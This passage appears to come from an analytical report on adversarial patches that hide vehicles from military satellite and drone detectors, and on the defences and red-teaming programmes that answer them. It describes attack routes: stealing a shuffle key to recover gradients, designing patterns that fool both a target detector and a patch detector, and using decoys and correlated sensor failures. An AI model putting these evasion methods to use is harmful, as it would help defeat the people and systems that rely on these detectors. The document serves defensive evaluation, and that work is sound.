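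Their own method, ARMOR, replaces the computed attack with two steps that need little computation. The program blacks out everything outside the boxes that mark the cars, so the detector has to learn from the cars and not from the street. It also pastes a patch of random pixels onto each car, which trains the detector to recognise cars with partly covered roofs. A detector trained only on blacked-out pictures reported many cars that weren't there, so the program mixes the original pictures back in at the end.

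Wang and colleagues tested ARMOR on a side street, apparently the one that Du and colleagues filmed, and on drone pictures of a car park. The table shows the detector's average confidence in the real cars. A detector normally reports a car if its confidence is at least 0.5.

| Test | No local training | Ordinary local training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, patch designed on the first model | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
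| Street, patch designed with knowledge of the defence | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Car park, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park, patch designed on the first model | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Car park, patch designed with knowledge of the defence | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Street, printed patch designed on the first model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Street with motion blur, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
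| Street with motion blur, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

These are large gains for a method that needs no extra labels. The drawback is small in sharp pictures, but in blurred ones ARMOR's confidence in cars without patches fell to 0.65, while the ordinary model's stayed at 0.95. ARMOR would therefore probably miss more cars when there is no attack.

The street test used only 63 pictures, all from the same camera as the training pictures, so it provides little evidence of how well a detector would work on airfields it has never seen. Blacking out the background may also reduce accuracy more in satellite images, where a car is only about 15 pixels long and the road around it helps to identify it.

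In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning-Based Overhead Imaging*, Braun, Reisman and colleagues (2022) compared three other approaches for intelligence work: checking detections against known patterns of activity, looking for anomalies in the model's internal representation of the image, and training methods inspired by biology. The biologically inspired methods did best, with gains of up to 34.6 percent over training with ordinary variations of the images and up to 80.4 percent over training without them. An agency would also want to know how well the methods work against attacks designed to defeat them.

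### Scrambling and rescaling the picture

Zhang and colleagues don't say exactly how much RAND's secret pixel shuffle weakened attacks. The shuffle lowered the model's accuracy by 20 percent, from 73 percent to 53 percent if they meant percentage points, or to about 58 percent if they meant a relative drop.

The shuffle's loss of accuracy is worthwhile only if attacks are common. Without the shuffle, the model was right 73 percent of the time on unaltered pictures and 18 percent of the time under a black-box attack. Suppose the shuffle stopped every attack and left accuracy at 53 percent. If q is the share of pictures that an opponent has altered, the model is equally accurate with and without the shuffle when 73(1 − q) + 18q = 53, so q is about 0.36. If the shuffle left accuracy at 58 percent, q would be about 0.27. An opponent will alter far fewer than a quarter of all satellite tiles.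 The agency might still accept the loss if the altered tiles were the ones that mattered, but it would then miss more of the launchers that nobody had disguised.

The attacker's best response is to steal the key. A shuffle only reorders the pixels, so an attacker who has the key can compute the gradient for the shuffled picture and put its entries back in their original places, which gives an exact white-box attack. The software needs both the weights and the key to label a picture, so an attacker who gets access to one may well find the other in the same place.

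Running detectors at several scales is a defence that doesn't depend on secrecy. RAND's patches stopped working after a small change in size, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon enlarge and shrink each image, run a separate model at each scale and combine the results. They expect a patch to fail at one or more of the scales. If the models disagree, a person can check the image.

They didn't test this as a defence. If a patch fooled each of three models 90 percent of the time, and the failures were independent, it would fool all three 73 percent of the time (0.9³). The real figure could be higher, because a patch that covers most of a roof hides the same roof from every model. An attacker who expects the defence can also design one pattern for all three sizes, by having the program lower the highest confidence at any of them.

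Checking a scene at several sizes takes more computing and can produce more false alarms. Using half, normal and double size means processing 0.25 + 1 + 4 = 5.25 times as many pixels. If each of the three models raises a false alarm on 1 percent of a million empty tiles, and the agency accepts a report from any of them, analysts could get up to 30,000 false reports instead of 10,000. Shrinking also works poorly for small targets. At half size, a 15-pixel car is seven or eight pixels long, and enlarging the picture doesn't add detail.

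Zhang and colleagues suggest using a single model that can recognize the target at the smallest possible size, which would take fewer resources. An opponent would then need a very large pattern to affect the model. This approach seems better for satellites, though such a model is hard to build.

### Looking for the patch

A pattern that hides an aircraft from an aircraft detector might be easy for another detector to find. Van Etten (2022) tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* at IQT Labs, the research arm of an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. He pasted ten patches from two earlier studies onto 1,667 image tiles from RarePlanes, a public collection of satellite images of aircraft, varying the patches' size and position at random (Van Etten, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*). He then trained a detector to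 find the patches and tested it on 1,029 other images, where it scored an F1 of 0.999 out of 1.

The test used new images but the same ten patches as the training data, so it shows only that an agency can find a known patch. That is still useful, because an opponent who has painted one pattern on forty aircraft can't quickly repaint them all.

In a second, harder experiment, Van Etten computed 24 patches, some of them partly transparent, to hide buses, cars, lorries and vans in VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs taken from many heights and angles. He trained the patch detector on only ten of the patches and tested it on all 24.

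| | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Vehicle detector, no patches | 0.55 |
| Vehicle detector, patches on the vehicles | 0.38 |
| Patch detector, all 24 patches | 0.68 |
| Patch detector, the ten patches it trained on | 0.75 |
| Patch detector, 12 of the other 14 | 0.73 |
| Patch detector, the remaining two | 0.12 and 0.13 |

Van Etten concludes that the patches were on average 24 percent easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide. The 24 percent comes from detection scores of 0.68 for the patches and 0.55 for vehicles without patches. The vehicle detector was fairly weak, so the comparison makes the patch detector look slightly better than it is. But the patch detector did nearly as well on 12 patches it had never seen as on those it had trained on, which is better evidence for the defence than the 0.999 figure.

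The two exceptions were black-and-white patches, which an attacker could use to get past this defence. One of them cut the vehicle detector's score to 0.25, the lowest of all 24, and the patch detector almost never found it. Van Etten thinks these two escaped detection because they looked different from the ten training patches. Colour may not be the whole explanation, since two of the training patches have "gray" in their names too. He didn't design either patch to evade the patch detector. An attacker who wanted to evade it could add its confidence to the quantity the program minimizes, and search for a pattern that fools both models.

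Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find, so the attacker has to compromise. The attacker can also exploit the defence by laying patches on empty ground. Each patch then triggers a report, and analysts have to find out which ones have something under them.

Finding and masking a patch doesn't always let the detector find the target either. Wang and colleagues tested PAD, a method that finds and masks suspicious areas without having seen the patches before. In one picture, PAD found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch had been masked. The mask covered the same part of the roof as the patch had. It would make more sense for an agency with analysts to send the picture to one of them than to erase the patch and run the model again.

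### Combining optical, radar and signals data

An opponent who wants to hide from optical, radar and signals sensors at once has to solve three different problems. The defender then needs a rule for when the sensors disagree, and the simplest is a majority vote. If each of three sensors independently detects a launcher 80 percent of the time, at least two of them detect it about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

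But the opponent can make two sensors fail together without using an adversarial pattern. If the crew puts a net over the launcher and turns off the radio, the optical and signals systems might each detect the launcher only 10 percent of the time. Radar still detects it 80 percent of the time, but the other two sensors usually outvote radar, so the vote now succeeds only about 15 percent of the time.

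Here is what six satellite passes over that launcher might look like:

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Pass 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Radar | Detected | Detected | – | Detected | – | Detected |
| Signals | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Majority vote | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A system that votes on each pass and keeps no record of earlier passes never reports anything. One that records where each detection was would find four radar detections in the same place. If radar raises false alarms at random on 1 percent of empty tiles, the chance of four or more in six passes over a given tile is about 15 × 0.01⁴, or 0.00000015. Across a million tiles, that is 0.15 false reports on average, compared with 10,000 from a single radar pass.

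In practice, false alarms aren't that random. A rock that looks like a launcher on one pass will look like one on the next, so the tracker will report some rocks as launchers with high confidence. But an analyst can permanently dismiss each rock, which isn't possible with false alarms that appear somewhere new on every pass.

Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of tracking because of a fatal accident. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser sensor. According to RAND's reading of the official investigation, two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a vote among the sensors would also have failed. The software instead relied on whichever sensor reported something. In the last 5.6 seconds it changed its label for her at least six times and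 discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Investigators reported that a later version, which kept the earlier positions when the label changed, would have prevented the collision.

The accident is a good argument for keeping the history, but a car's sensors detect the same person many times a second, while a satellite might pass four times a day. A launcher that drives 50 kilometres overnight looks like a new object in the morning, so moving often is a good counter to tracking. A better decoy is another, such as an inflatable launcher with a metal reflector and a cheap radio, which would give all three sensors something to detect.

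RAND didn't build or attack a combined system. The nearest experiment among these, on a smaller scale, is *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kalin, Noever and colleagues, 2021), which trained separate classifiers on visible, infrared and single-colour versions of aerial vehicle pictures. The infrared classifier resisted two simple one-step attacks designed on the other versions, but switching to it didn't stop the other four types of attack. It also had the lowest accuracy on clean pictures, at 74 percent against 76 to 80 percent for the others.

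This is weaker evidence against a second sensor than it looks. The researchers altered the infrared image files directly, but paint that forms a pattern in visible light may not form one in infrared. They also tested each classifier alone, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would have done together.

### What reviewers never see

Human review usually comes at the end of the targeting process. In a 2026 US exercise in Morocco, a person approved the target before the artillery fired, according to CBS News (2026). An officer said that software had cut the time needed for the decision from two or three hours to three minutes. In three minutes, a reviewer can check whether an object marked by the software is a launcher, but can't search for launchers the software missed.

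An agency can ask analysts to check some of the tiles that the detector didn't flag. In the earlier example of a million tiles, the detector left about 990,000 unflagged, with ten missed targets among them. If analysts check n of these N tiles at random, their chance of finding at least one target is:

1 − (1 − n/N)^10

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missed target, analysts must check about 256,000 tiles. At a minute per tile, that takes roughly 4,270 hours, or two years of work for one analyst. Even a 50 percent chance requires checking about 66,000 tiles. If there were only one missed target, analysts would have to check 95 percent of all the tiles for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

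Finding one miss wouldn't prove that anyone had attacked the detector, since it misses ten targets on a normal day. If an attack raised that number to 50, a random check of 5 percent of the tiles would find an average of 2.5 missed targets, compared with 0.5 without the attack. The analysts could easily attribute the difference to chance.

Analysts can therefore do much better by choosing where to look than by sampling at random. If all ten missed targets were within 20,000 tiles around known bases and roads, analysts would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one by checking about 5,200 tiles, which would take 86 hours. The opponent could respond by parking elsewhere, though there are limits to where a large missile launcher can go.

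Checking the detector against targets the agency already knows about would take even less effort. Suppose intercepted signals or an analyst's work have placed 50 aircraft on particular airfields. A detector that normally finds 90 percent should flag about 45 of them. If it flags only 25, something is wrong, and the check takes an hour or so. The check won't reveal a patterned launcher that no other source has noticed, but an opponent who has a working pattern will probably use it on more than one vehicle.

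Analysts could also check boxes that fell just short of the confidence threshold. In Wang and colleagues' street test, the strongest patch lowered the ordinary detector's average confidence to 0.14, so it reported hardly any cars. Its average precision was still 0.95 because the cars scored higher than nearly everything else in the pictures. A lower threshold would therefore have found most of them with few false alarms. It would produce more false alarms across a million satellite tiles, which contain many more car-like objects than one familiar street. Checking the strongest rejected boxes would still be much better than checking a random sample.

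Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon have staff watch its models for patterns of failure. They argue that an opponent is unlikely to keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the other side finds each new version within a few days.

### Attackers who know the defence

Some defences only stop the attacker from calculating a useful gradient, and leave the model as easy to fool as before. For example, the defender of the toy aircraft classifier, which has 10,000 pixel weights of 0.01 or −0.01, might round every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the model receives it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A standard gradient attack fails, and the defender may wrongly report that the defence works.

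An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when computing the gradient, then shifts every pixel by 0.01 as before. The levels are about 0.067 apart, so about 15 percent of the pixels cross into the next level, and each of those moves by 0.067. The average shift is still 0.01 per pixel (0.15 × 0.067), and the score still falls by about 1.0, so the rounding defeated the test without protecting the classifier. Wang and colleagues note that informed attackers have broken JPEG compression and several similar defences.

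Their own results show how much an attacker's knowledge can matter. The rival methods kept an average confidence of 0.31 to 0.48 against a patch designed without knowledge of the defence, but only 0.14 to 0.30 against the stronger patch. Even the stronger patch was a fairly mild test, because the researchers designed it on the model that the rivals shared and did not account for the compression or patch removal that some of them added.

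Wang and colleagues tested ARMOR harder by designing new patches against it, changing one part of the attack at a time. The original informed attack had left ARMOR's confidence at 0.62. Lowering the average score instead of the highest one brought it to 0.52. Starting from a random pattern instead of the older patch brought it to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. This is the worst result so far, but they didn't report combining the changes, which might lower confidence further.

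It is fair to object that a real opponent rarely knows this much, and the uninformed attack may be closer to what an agency would face in the first week of a war. But the uninformed attacker in this test had the defender's street pictures, which a foreign military might not have. An agency should want figures for both informed and uninformed attacks. If a defence does well only against attackers who don't know about it, its value depends on a secret that a single leak, or a published paper about the same method, could reveal.

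### GARD, SABER and testing before use

By 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was running a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, defences at the time tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often tested them with simple measures that had little relevance to security. The programme aimed to produce defences against a wider range of attacks and test them in realistic scenarios.

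Its public products are mostly tools. They include Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which contains attacks and defences that developers can run on their own models; and APRICOT, a set of photographs of physical patches. Researchers at Google contributed a set of deliberately simple defences for people to practise on.

In March 2024, DARPA's Matt Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical patches and added noise, and that the Pentagon's digital and AI office had received some of them. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports no measurements to support this claim. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. GARD probably improved the way researchers test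 defences, but it is much less clear whether it found one that would protect a satellite detector.

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team will combine physical tricks, adversarial patterns, hacking and electronic jamming. The operational risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER*, and nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings.

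Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out a 24-month plan with two exercises of nine months each. The first is an attack on a self-driving ground vehicle and the second an attack on a drone. The plan scores the red team by:

R = 1/(aP + bT + cC)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its speed without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. If the weights are equal, the attack halves the vehicle's speed, T is 0.6 and C is 0.4, then P, T and C average 0.50 and R is 2. Under the plan, R should rise by 20 percent by the third of four experiments, which here means lowering that average to about 0.42.

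R rises when the attackers get better, so it doesn't directly measure any defence. Neither exercise involves satellite images, and testers get feedback much more quickly from a vehicle that slows down in front of them than from a detector that silently misses a bomber. The methods for combining hacking with physical attacks could still carry over to satellite models.

In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems to develop attack methods and tools. If the 24 months began around then, the programme would run until early 2028. No results appear to be public as of late 2026.

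The lack of an agreed test was already a concern in 2020, when Shipp, Clouse and colleagues wrote in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that researchers had not sufficiently investigated how to evaluate the security of AI models. Five years later Bastian, a co-author of that paper and by then SABER's manager, told companies that no Pentagon organization had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, and that the Pentagon had nowhere for such teams to practise.

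He contrasted this with ordinary cybersecurity, where a 2020 Pentagon guidebook sets out six phases of testing, ending with a team that plays the enemy. AI had no equivalent series. As of March 2025, a rule requiring adversarial testing before a model entered service would therefore have had no standard procedure to refer to. The NSA's 2025 advice on data security also does not require an agency to test its own model by attacking it.

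An agency can still write a test into a contract, which may be the quickest way to get detectors tested when commercial firms sell detections to NGA. A useful clause would require the supplier to give an independent team the model's weights and a description of its defences, and would fix the false alarm rate in advance. The supplier would then have to report how many targets the detector missed in clean images, images with random patterns and images with patterns designed to fool it.
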